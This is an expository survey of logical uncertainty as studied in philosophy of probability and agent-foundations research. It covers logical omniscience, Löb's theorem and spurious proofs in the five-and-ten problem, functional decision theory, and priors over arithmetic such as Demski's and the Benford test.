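# Logical uncertainty in models of agents, and whether a computation can be evidence for a mathematical truth

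## What is a logical fact, and how can anyone be uncertain of one?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement even though definitions and axioms already settle whether it is true. For example, a person may not have worked out whether 1,000,003 is prime, or a computer program may have to act before it finishes a calculation. Philosophers of probability took up the problem in the middle of the twentieth century, and it later became a central topic in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that builds mathematical models of idealised agents. Researchers in this field want to know what probabilities a reasoner should give to such statements and what could count as evidence for them. A proof counts, but it is much less clear whether a calculator's display or the result of a long computer run counts in the same way.

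The usual example is a remote digit of pi, say the one in decimal place 10^100 (a googol). It has only one value, which no event could change. But nobody knows it, and the known methods of computing it would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. A sensible person who had to bet would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%. This describes the person's uncertainty, since nothing about the digit is random. MacFie (2017) points out in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* that these probabilities can be updated much as ordinary ones are. For example, someone who learns only that the digit is odd will spread belief evenly over 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. MacFie calls this deductive uncertainty and contrasts it with physical uncertainty, such as not knowing whether it will rain tomorrow. Someone unsure about the rain is missing an observation,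 while someone unsure about the digit already has all the relevant information and lacks only the reasoning.

### Facts, proofs and programs

A logical fact is a statement whose truth is settled by definitions and axioms alone, whereas the truth of an empirical fact depends on how the physical world is. To make "settled" exact, logicians use a formal system, which consists of a precise language, a list of axioms, and rules of inference so explicit that a machine could check their use. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule, and a theorem is the last line of a proof. By default, this report uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. They describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if zero has a property,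 and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. The proof length of a statement is the number of symbols in its shortest proof. It depends on the system, since extra axioms can make a proof shorter.

PA can express "program p outputs x" as a statement about numbers, although it has no terms for computers. At any moment in a run, the program's complete state (its memory and its place in the instructions) is a finite string of symbols, which a number can encode. A transition rule determines each state from the one before, and this rule can be defined as a relation between numbers using addition and multiplication. A single number can also encode the whole sequence of states. So "program p outputs x" becomes the claim that some number encodes a sequence that starts in p's initial state, obeys the transition rule at every step, and ends in a halted state with x as the output.

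Whenever a claim of this form is true, PA proves it, because a proof can write out the run and check it line by line. If the run is long, so is this proof, though a much shorter one may exist. Suppose a program starts with a switch in the "off" position, flips it a googol times, and then reports its final position. Nobody could write out the run, but induction shows in a few lines that the switch is off after every even number of flips, and a googol is even. A program can also compute the digit of pi, by adding up a series for pi until the error is too small to affect that digit. Which digit the program outputs is a logical fact, but no comparable shortcut to it is known.

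### Why coherent probabilities leave no room for doubt

But the ordinary rules of probability forbid the 10%. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, state these rules for sentences. A tautology (a sentence true under every assignment of truth values) has probability 1, and a contradiction has probability 0. If one sentence follows from another, it is at least as probable. If two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Probabilities that obey these rules are coherent. They state the rules for propositional logic, where truth tables determine what follows from what. In arithmetic, "follows" must also cover inferences that depend on "every" and "some".

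Let T be any theorem of PA. Its proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many axioms, A₁ to Aₖ. Suppose an agent is certain of each of them.

- Each axiom's negation has probability 0, so the probability that at least one of the k axioms is false is at most a sum of k zeros.
- The conjunction A of the axioms therefore has probability 1.
- T follows from A, so P(T) ≥ P(A) = 1.

Hence P(T) = 1, and the negation of T has probability 0. If the digit is 7, a coherent agent who accepts PA gives 7 probability 1 and every other digit probability 0. Philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience. The derivation holds for proofs of any length, so a theorem whose shortest proof is too long for anyone to write out is as certain for this agent as 2 + 2 = 4.

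Many philosophers defend coherence with an argument about betting. Garber's 1983 paper, *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, uses the standard definition: a person's degrees of belief are coherent if no series of bets based on them would lose money in every possible state of the world. Suppose someone pays ten cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the digit is 3. If the digit is in fact 7, it is 7 in every possible state of the world, so the buyer is certain to lose ten cents. But a bookmaker who wanted to exploit the buyer would first have to find out the digit, and until somebody does, neither of them can tell the losing tickets from the winning one. So it is doubtful that the buyer has made a mistake that matters for action.

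*Logical Uncertainty*, an introductory article by Bloom and Demski on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, presents a stranger argument against intermediate probabilities. Suppose that a bettor gives probability 0.5 to the digit's being odd and 0.5 to its being even. One of these is false, and in classical logic a falsehood of this kind implies anything, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars. The bet then seems to be worth at least half a billion dollars. If "the digit is odd" is the false option, then "if the digit is odd, I win a billion dollars" is a theorem. But the bettor could prove it this way only by first proving that the digit is even, and then "odd" would no longer have probability 0.5. The inflated value comes from combining a limited reasoner's doubt with an unlimited reasoner's knowledge of every implication. This suggests holding people only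 to the implications they have worked out.

### From Good to Seidenfeld

The statistician I. J. Good had proposed more or less this remedy decades earlier. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) considers the proposition that the millionth figure of pi is a 7. For betting purposes, it is natural to give this a probability of about 1/10, but the theory allows only 0 or 1. (Jean Guilloud and Martine Bouyer computed a million decimals in 1973. The last is a 1, so the coherent value was always 0.) The restriction comes from an axiom that gives equivalent propositions equal probabilities. Good's replacement begins "If you have seen that E and F are equivalent", which makes probabilities depend on what you have seen so far. A theorem gets probability 1 once you have proved it. Finding a contradiction in a body of beliefs makes them unreasonable from then on, rather than showing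 that they always were. Good thought this also mattered in practice, since applied mathematicians and chess players often save time by assuming a result that merely seems very likely. He later called probabilities that change through thinking alone "evolving" or "dynamic".

L. J. Savage, whose axioms for rational choice are among the foundations of Bayesian statistics, conceded the difficulty in 1967. Savage wrote that a person who had to risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He suspected that any attempt to build the cost of thinking into the theory would lead to paradox, but could not show it. Ian Hacking replied the same year with what he called a "slightly more realistic" personal probability. He replaced logical possibility with personal possibility, in which something is possible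 for me if I do not know it to be false. I may know one statement, and know that it implies another, and still not know the second because I have never drawn the inference. On this view, all ten values of the digit are possible for the bettor, who can assign each a probability of 10% without breaking any rule.

Garber argued that logical omniscience is a harmful simplification even in the theory of empirical science. Einstein grew more confident of general relativity when he found that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for half a century. The observation already had probability 1, so it could not raise the probability of anything. Einstein learned that the theory entailed the observation, which a logically omniscient agent would have known from the start. Garber also objected that assuming omniscience means treating two quite similar kinds of ignorance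 differently. Under that assumption, a person is irrational for not knowing the least prime above one million, but not for not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. Garber called this asymmetry absurd "on the face of it".

Garber compared two ways to model an agent learning that a hypothesis h entails some evidence e. In the first, the agent updates on the entailment, but this changes nothing if the entailment already has probability 1. In the second, the agent sets the probability of e given h to 1 and then adjusts its other probabilities until they are coherent. This gives little guidance, because many adjustments would work, and some would raise the probability of h while others would lower it. Garber repaired the first model by treating "h entails e" as a new elementary sentence whose probability coherence alone does not force to 1.

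Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber style?*, argues that this type of repair has serious internal difficulties and that an ordinary Bayesian can handle old evidence without it. If Howson is right, the Mercury case gives no reason to abandon omniscience. Garber's complaint about the prime and the library would still stand, because it does not depend on how Bayesians handle old evidence.

In a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, Haim Gaifman applied the idea to arithmetic. Gaifman's agent assigns probabilities to a limited set of sentences, and those probabilities have to respect only the deductions the agent can make. An agent with more resources must respect more deductions. Logical induction, an algorithm that agent-foundations researchers published in 2016, also belongs to this line of work, since it revises its probabilities for mathematical statements as it continues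 to reason.

Hacking, Garber and Gaifman all weaken the rules until the uncertain person counts as coherent. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane keep the rules. In a 2012 paper they asked what kind of uncertainty this is, and whether personal probability can express it. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019), they restate Savage's challenge as that of representing uncertainty so that a person can learn from "mere thinking and/or computing". Their proposal uses a rate of incoherence, which measures how large a sure loss a person's bets allow in proportion to the sums at stake. A person who gives each digit 10% is incoherent by a definite amount, which further thought can aim to reduce. This is attractive because it keeps the full theory as a standard, but the rate doesn't help the person find the digit. Since all ten digits get the same 10%, the rate is the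 same whichever digit is correct, and only the bets that produce the loss depend on the answer.

### Three ways for a statement to be undecided

The digit example used so far is the simplest case. Mathematical statements can be open in three ways, and each raises a different difficulty for assigning probabilities.

A finite computation can decide some logical facts, such as the digit of pi or what a program outputs when it is certain to halt. The only obstacle is the amount of computation required. A bet on such a statement has a definite winner, which is why MacFie restricts attention to problems that some algorithm can decide. Even here, it is not obvious why 10% is the right number. As MacFie notes, the best answer to a single question is the truth, so one has to judge a method of answering over a class of questions, under a limit on computing time. Suppose the question is whether a given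 digit is a 7, the penalty is the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), and 7 comes up a tenth of the time. Then always answering 10% gives an average penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for always answering 0 and 0.25 for always answering 50%. So 10% is the best constant answer, and only a method that can tell some digits from others will beat it.

Other statements have a proof that nobody has found yet. The four colour theorem was one of these until 1976. Mathematicians had coloured many maps without finding a counterexample, but no number of successes could prove it. Kurt Gödel gave another example in a 1951 lecture, which MacFie quotes: for every n, there is a nonzero digit between the n-th and the n²-th decimal of pi. Gödel held that the probability of this claim tends to 1 as one verifies it for larger n. The logician George Boolos later doubted that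 it makes sense to ask for which n the probability would pass 0.999.

A proof of the claim soon followed. In 1953 Kurt Mahler showed that no fraction p/q with q of at least 2 comes closer to pi than 1/q^42. A run of zeros from just after the n-th decimal to just before the n²-th would put pi within 10^−(n²−1) of a fraction whose denominator is 10^n, and Mahler's bound rules that out for every n above 42. The known digits of pi settle the remaining cases, except n = 1, where there are no digits in between. So when Gödel spoke of a probability approaching 1, a coherent agent who accepted the axioms behind Mahler's proof would already have been certain. Boolos's question of how confident the rest of us should have been before the proof is harder to answer.

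Finally, some statements are independent of the axioms: the system neither proves nor refutes them. Gödel showed that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, and logicians generally accept that PA cannot refute it either. The derivation of omniscience does not apply to such statements, so an agent certain only of PA's axioms can coherently give "PA is consistent" a probability of 0.5. But a bet on an independent statement may never pay out, because no proof or refutation in the system exists to settle it. Independence is also relative to a system. Standard set theory proves that PA is consistent, so the statement is a logical fact given the axioms of set theory but an open question given those of PA alone.

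Independent statements can look much like statements about a program's output. Suppose a program works through all the proofs in PA and halts if it finds a contradiction. If it halts, the run can be written out as a proof in PA that it does. If it never halts, there is no finished run to write out, and PA has no proof that it runs forever. Watching the program run for a year without halting does not show whether it ever will.

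## Why do formal models of agents need beliefs about mathematics?

Anyone who acts in the world depends on mathematical statements they have not proved, because predicting what a physical system will do means working out what its laws imply. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in agent foundations, explain this by comparing two imaginary agents. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He stands outside the game, affects it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows how any given game would respond to any sequence of button presses, so all his uncertainty is about empirical facts.

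The best-known formal model of an agent like Alexei is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI itself, so the agent needs more computation than any environment it considers.

Emmy, the other agent, lives inside the world she acts on. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, and she is too small to hold an exact model of her surroundings. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents embedded, and every person and every computer is one. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), their essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that Emmy might know the true physics and the initial conditions but still be able to infer their consequences only very roughly. If the laws are a deterministic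 transition rule, then what they imply about tomorrow is a logical fact, like the output of a program, and Emmy can be unsure of it even if she has every observation she needs.

This also affects how Emmy learns. A Bayesian raises or lowers the probability of a hypothesis according to how strongly it predicted what she saw. If Emmy can't work out what a hypothesis predicts, she doesn't know how much to change its probability. Einstein was in this position until he calculated what general relativity predicted for Mercury's orbit.

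### A choice as a statement of arithmetic

An embedded agent's own choice is the most awkward logical fact it has to reason about. Alexei can treat the game as a function, try different inputs in his head, and pick the best. Emmy has no such function, because her decision is part of the environment she is trying to predict. If she is a deterministic program, her decision is that program's output, which is a logical fact.

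Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posts as cousin_it on the discussion site LessWrong, turned this into a small formal model. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, describes a world program that calls an agent program and returns the agent's payoff. The agent can read the source code of both. His example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A reliable predictor has filled the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Write A() for the agent and U() for the world, and let 1 mean taking the opaque box and 2 mean taking both:

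```
U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() = 1, otherwise 0
    if A() = 1, return box2
    otherwise return box1 + box2

A():
    search for proofs, up to a fixed length, of statements
        "if A() = a then U() = u"
    return the a that goes with the largest u found
```

The first call to A() is the predictor's simulation, and the second is the agent's real choice. Neither program takes any input. A follow-up post, *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), stresses that the output of such a program is already determined, so the agent has to "control" a number that could not have been different.

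The statements "A() = 1" and "A() = 2" are claims about numbers, by the encoding of program runs described earlier. Only one of them is true, and the source code determines which. So when the agent asks "what if A() = 1?", it may be asking what follows from a false statement of arithmetic. Ordinary probability doesn't help, because a coherent agent that knows its own code gives its actual choice probability 1 and every other choice probability 0. The probability of a payoff given some other choice is then 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

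Slepnev's agent can still prove, from the code of U() alone, that A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000 and that A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000. It then takes the action whose theorem gives the highest payoff. Taking that action makes the "if" part of the theorem true, so the agent receives the stated amount, as long as PA proves only truths. Since it has found a theorem with a payoff of $1,000,000, it must end up with at least that much, and in this world only A() = 1 pays so well. PA can also prove that A() is not 2 by tracing the agent's entire run, but that proof has to record the whole search, so it is longer than any proof the search examines. The agent therefore acts without having found that proof, which is why it can reason sensibly about the actions it could take.

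### How an agent can prove that ten dollars is worth less than five

This success depends on details of the search. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant give these programs:

```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5

A():
    search for a proof of a statement of the form
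        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
    if there is one with x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the agent searches for long enough, it always finds a proof that the five is better and so takes the five, even though the ten is worth more. To see why, let P be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

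1. Suppose PA proves P. Then the agent finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and it returns 5.
2. U() therefore returns 5, and the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because "A() = 10" is false and a false statement implies anything.
3. So if PA proves P, then P is true. This argument uses nothing but the source code of the two programs, and PA can carry it out.
4. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, whenever PA proves "if PA proves P, then P", it also proves P.
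5. PA therefore proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes five dollars.

The argument here rests entirely on Löb's theorem, which says that if PA proves "if PA proves P, then P", then PA proves P. The proof is short. Gödel's technique of self-reference gives a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "if PA proves L, then P". If PA proves L, then it proves this equivalent statement. It also proves that it proves L, so it proves P. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves L, then PA proves P". Combined with the theorem's assumption, this gives "if PA proves L, then P", which is equivalent to L. PA therefore proves L, and so it proves P.

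Everything the agent has proved is true. It can also prove that if it takes the ten it gets ten, and together with P this implies only that it does not take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call the argument for P a spurious proof. More learning or thinking would not correct the mistake, because the agent's own action makes P true.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their agent is slightly rigged, because it takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof that settles the payoffs, starting with the shortest, and take the better action. It would choose the ten, since reading U() gives the natural proof in a few lines. But a spurious proof can also be short. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger, describes a world where the better action sets off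 a long calculation before it pays out. The natural proof has to follow that calculation, while the spurious one can ignore it and may well be shorter. In the post's main example, a separate program supplies the agent with proofs. The program hands over only valid proofs, but it searches for a particular spurious one, which Löb's theorem guarantees it will find. The agent checks the proof, accepts it, and takes 5 when it could have had 10, so correct mathematical reasoning is not enough to ensure that an agent chooses well.

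One remedy is to keep the agent from learning its own choice too early. In Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), which builds on an idea of Vladimir Nesov's, the agent first checks whether its formal system proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action at once. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe. A system that proves only truths can then never prove that the agent will avoid an action, because the agent would take the action and make the theorem false. This blocks the spurious proof, since P and the fact that the ten pays ten would together imply that the agent does not take the ten. To run this check, the agent needs an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about provability that no program can answer in general. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen proved that, for one class of simple agents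 searching for proofs in a known order, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee the best choice. In these models, then, a good decision requires uncertainty about one particular logical fact.

Not every kind of uncertainty helps an agent choose well. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent who chooses between $1 and $100, with a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will flip her choice. If that happens, she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. She then concludes that if she takes the $100, a ray has almost certainly hit her, for a net loss of $900. So she takes the $1, and her belief about herself turns out to be accurate. Her probabilities are all well defined, but they lead her to the worse choice.

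Demski and Garrabrant consider forcing the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, so that it learns the results from experience. This helps in many cases, but the result of a random action can be a poor guide to what happens when the agent chooses that action deliberately. For example, if the agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its source code, a single random theft might go unpunished, while a settled policy of stealing would cost the agent the job.

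### The decision procedure as a cause

Yudkowsky and Soares take a different approach. Rather than keeping the agent ignorant of its choice, they change what it imagines when it considers an alternative. Their starting point is causal decision theory, on which one should choose the act that would cause the best results. In the version they use, the agent has probabilities P and a graph G, whose arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, she sets the variable for the act by hand, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this operation as "do". After observing x, a causal decision theorist chooses the act a that maximises the expected value V:

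E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

Functional decision theory moves the intervention. The agent's model contains variables for mathematical facts as well as physical ones. For example, it has a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of the probability (one hopes) on 7336. It also has a variable for the output of the agent's own decision procedure, given her model and observations. She sets that variable and follows the arrows from there:

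E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Her bodily movement depends on this logical node, and so does anything else in the world that computes the same function. Similarly, if two calculators are computing the same sum, both displays depend on that sum.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the two formulas lead to opposite choices. The causal decision theorist treats the prediction as a past event with a fixed probability p of being favourable. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both. In the functional decision theorist's graph, the logical node has arrows to both the act and the prediction. Setting the node to "one box" gives an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and setting it to "two boxes" gives 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box.

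She does not treat every correlation this way. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The lesion involves no computation of her decision, so her graph has no arrow from the logical node to the cancer, and she smokes if she enjoys it.

Causal decision theorists object that taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains, because leaving $1,000 behind cannot change whether the money is already there. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison changes the act while holding the prediction fixed, which means imagining that the agent's body does something her decision procedure did not output. They liken this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. If the procedure's output is varied instead, taking one box is better. They conclude that each theory has its own way of comparing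 acts "with everything else fixed", so the objection presupposes the causal theory and cannot independently support it.

The reply is harder to accept when the agent can see what is in the boxes. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because it expected her to take the right box. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, because if her decision procedure's output were "left", there would almost certainly be no bomb. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must recommend the option with the best payoff when the agent is certain of all the payoffs.

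Yudkowsky and Soares had already defended the same verdict in a milder case, a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. They would leave the $1,000 even when they can see the million in the second box, because agents who would take both almost always find that box empty. By the same reasoning, a policy of going left kills the agent once in a trillion trillion cases and saves $100 in all the others. That is a good argument for building an agent with this policy, but it doesn't settle what someone looking at the bomb should do. Schwarz, who criticizes the theory in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), concedes that in a similar case about blackmail neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

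Policies can matter even without a supernaturally good predictor. In a game from Demski and Garrabrant, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she does best to show it, because she then loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that any card she doesn't show is high, and she will lose a dollar on every high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, she loses 25 cents every time. Under updateless reasoning, which chooses the best policy by one's prior beliefs, she hides even a low card. But this requires a prior that already covers every situation, and an embedded agent keeps thinking of possibilities, including mathematical ones, that it had not considered before.

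For logical uncertainty, the most serious difficulty with functional decision theory is the graph it uses to evaluate options. To evaluate an option she rejects, the agent has to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions, known as logical counterfactuals, the main drawback of their theory. They take the graph as given, and in 2017 they had no method for inferring its logical arrows from observation.

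Schwarz doubts that one can suppose a mathematical falsehood in the way the theory needs. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, and they refute the supposition by deriving a contradiction. By this standard, if the procedure's output were "two boxes", the opaque box would be both empty and full. The agent's revised probabilities would also be incoherent, because she would stay certain of the axioms of arithmetic while denying something they entail.

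Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture, unproved when they wrote, were false. But this example only helps when the reasoner doesn't know whether the statement is true. It therefore applies to an agent who hasn't yet worked out her own choice, but not to one who already knows it and asks what would have happened if she had chosen differently. Any general answer has to separate the useful consequences of a false statement from the spurious ones, and some researchers have proposed using the length of the proofs to do this.

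### Claims that are part physical and part logical

The graph in functional decision theory mixes physical and logical variables, and many ordinary statements also depend on both kinds of fact. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Mixed Reference*, gives the example of a table with a pile of two apples and a pile of three, and the statement that multiplying the numbers in the two piles gives six. The table holds only five apples, so no collection of six makes the statement true. The statement isn't pure mathematics either, because taking an apple away would make it false. Its truth depends on the physical fact that the piles contain two and three apples and the logical fact that 2 × 3 = 6. Yudkowsky calls this a mixed reference and conjectures that every meaningful statement reduces to some combination of physical and logical parts.

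A person can be unsure of such a claim because they lack either the observation or the calculation. Someone who has counted 347 rows of 589 trees in an orchard but has not multiplied the numbers does not know how many trees there are, and neither does someone who knows that 347 × 589 = 204,383 but has not seen the orchard.

Yudkowsky treats counterfactuals in the same way. Nothing in the actual arrangement of particles directly makes it true that if Oswald had not shot Kennedy, nobody else would have. On this account, the truth of that claim depends on a physical part, which is the real causal structure of the events, and a logical part, which is the rule for changing one variable and recalculating the others. Pearl's work supplies that rule for physical causes, but the rule is missing when the changed variable is a mathematical fact, as in functional decision theory.

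The physical part can also be doubtful. "The predictor will foresee that I take one box" combines a claim about a function's output with a claim that the predictor's brain or machine computes that function. MacAskill argues that the second claim has no definite truth value, because which algorithm a physical process runs depends on how we interpret its states. If that is right, a functional decision theorist could know everything about physics and arithmetic and still not know which parts of the world her decision controls.

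## Can an ordinary prior learn from proofs as they arrive?

The most obvious way to learn mathematics gradually is to treat each new proof as an observation. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which gives every statement a probability before any evidence. After learning E, the Bayesian changes the probability of F from P(F) to P(F given E), which is P(F and E) divided by P(E). E is usually something like a dial reading, but here it would be a newly proved theorem.

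A prior spreads probability over a set of possibilities, and for mathematics the natural candidates are complete theories. A theory is complete if, for every sentence, it contains either that sentence or its negation. PA is not complete, since it can neither prove nor disprove its own consistency, but it has infinitely many complete and consistent extensions. In 1964 Gaifman showed that any coherent prior for arithmetic amounts to a weighting of these extensions, with the probability of a sentence equal to the total weight of the extensions that contain it.

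### Building a theory at random

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) chooses them by a random process. Starting from the axioms of PA, the process runs as follows:

1. Draw a sentence at random from a simple grammar that favours short sentences.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with the axioms and everything kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
3. Go back to step 1, and continue forever.

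The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that the process ever keeps it. A theorem never contradicts the sentences already kept and has the same positive chance of coming up in every round, so the process eventually keeps it with probability 1. For any other sentence, the process eventually keeps either it or its negation, but never both. Demski uses arguments like these to show that the prior is coherent. The prior also gives positive probability to every sentence that PA does not refute, because any such sentence might come up first. A Bayesian needs this, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

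The prior does not guarantee that confidence in "every number has property Q" will approach certainty as more numbers turn out to have it. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) identified two requirements for this in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*. The first, which they name after Gaifman, is that the probability of "every number has Q" must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. The second, named after the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, is roughly that a sentence must have positive probability if it is true in some model whose objects can all be told apart by name.

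It is easy to see why these conditions are enough. "Every number has Q" implies that the first n numbers have it, so

P(all have Q, given that the first n do) = P(all have Q) / P(the first n have Q).

The Gaifman condition makes the denominator converge to the numerator, and the Cournot condition ensures that the numerator is not zero, so the ratio tends to 1. Hutter and colleagues prove that the conditions are also necessary, and that priors meeting both exist.

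But in arithmetic, a coherent prior that satisfies the Gaifman condition must give probability 1 to every true sentence. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. PA settles each instance by a finite calculation. If the conjecture is true, a coherent prior therefore gives every instance probability 1, and the Gaifman condition then forces the conjecture itself to probability 1, whether or not PA can prove it. The same reasoning extends to every other true sentence of arithmetic. No program could compute such a prior, even by producing estimates that eventually settle on the right values.

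Demski's prior is easier to approximate, but no program can compute it either. Suppose a program D always halts, returning "yes" for every theorem of PA, "no" for every sentence that PA refutes, and either answer for independent sentences. We can use the self-reference technique behind Löb's theorem to write a program q that runs D on the sentence "q outputs 0", then outputs 1 if D returns "yes" and 0 if D returns "no".

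- If D answers "yes", q outputs 1. PA can prove this by writing out the run, so it refutes "q outputs 0", and D should have answered "no".
- If D answers "no", q outputs 0. PA can prove this too, and D should have answered "yes".

So D cannot exist. In logicians' terms, no program separates the theorems from the refutable sentences. A computable coherent prior would give us such a program, which would compute a sentence's probability to within 0.1 and answer "yes" if the result was above a half.

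A program can approximate Demski's prior by building many random theories and searching each one for contradictions for a limited time. As the time limit rises, the fraction of these theories that contain a given sentence approaches the sentence's probability under the prior. The program cannot determine how close its estimate is, because a longer search might find more contradictions.

A coherent prior is already certain of every theorem, so only its approximations can learn from proofs, and their convergence in the long run guarantees little about how they behave in the meantime. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, point out that an approximation could assign any probability to a claim about a program's output until it ran the program, then switch to 1 or 0, and still converge. Such an approximation would be useless for guessing the results of computations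 that take too many resources to run.

### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposed a minimum standard for such guesses. Benford's law is the observation that in many collections of numbers the leading digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30.1% of the numbers begin with a 1. The powers of 3 provably follow it. The test uses a fast-growing sequence of powers of 3 that begins with 3³ = 27 and 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. The next term is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Probably nobody will ever know the first digit of that number, and someone who had to bet on whether it is a 1 could hardly do better than to assign a probability of 30.1%.

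A program passes the Benford test if, within a set time limit, it gives the statements "the n-th number in this sequence begins with a 1" probabilities that approach log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30103) as n grows. The test needs a whole sequence because a program that searches through all proofs will eventually settle any single statement of this kind. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) quotes Garrabrant's solution, which is to ask harder questions as the program gets more time.

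A program could pass by having the number 0.30103 written into it, so there is also a general version. Take any sequence of provable or refutable statements that a program can quickly recognise. Suppose that a fraction p of them are true, and that no quick program can pick out a subsequence with a noticeably different fraction. If a program k bits long picks out a subsequence, and r is the fraction of true statements among its first m members, then the requirement is

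|r − p| < c · k · √(log log m) / √m

for some constant c. Flips of a biased coin would satisfy this with probability 1, so the statements look like coin flips to anyone short of time. On every sequence of this kind, the probabilities must approach p. That the leading digits in the original test form such a sequence is an assumption, though a plausible one.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that passes the general test. To assign a probability to a statement, it looks for a short program that picks out a class of statements containing this one, and counts how often the members it has already settled are true. It then checks that frequency against subclasses picked out by other short programs, to see whether any of them gives a better estimate. Someone might similarly bet on an unfamiliar horse by its breed and age. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and in the conference version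 of the paper Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) note the more basic drawback that they don't try to make its probabilities obey the probability axioms in the limit.

The priors over theories have the opposite problem. Strictly speaking, a coherent prior fails the test at once, because it gives each statement in the sequence probability 0 or 1. But even when logic leaves the answer open, the idea behind Demski's prior does not lead to sensible frequencies. Paul Christiano noticed this, and Hahn gives an example in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Suppose φ(1), φ(2), ..., φ(10^100) are logically unrelated statements, and we learn that exactly 90% of them are true. With no other information, we should give each one probability 0.9.

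Demski's process is as likely to draw φ(n) as its negation, so it decides the statements by fair coin flips. After about 2 × 10^99 flips, it has made 10^99 statements false, the most the 90% rule allows, and must make the rest true. The average probability across the statements is right, but the process tends to reach statements with short descriptions first, so φ(7) gets a probability of about 0.5, as does φ(n) for any huge n that has a short formula. The prior thus makes simple cases more likely to be exceptions to the trend, for no mathematical reason.

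A modified version of the prior draws random computer programs instead of single sentences. Each program prints a list of sentences, possibly infinite, and the process keeps the whole list if it is consistent with the sentences already kept. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an approximation to this prior learns some patterns well before it could find the proofs. For example, if a fast program generates an endless series of theorems, their probabilities approach 1 as the series goes on, even if the proofs grow too quickly for the approximation to keep up. They call this property inductive coherence. But they have no reason to expect an inductively coherent approximation to give "the googol-th digit of pi is a 7" a probability of 10%.

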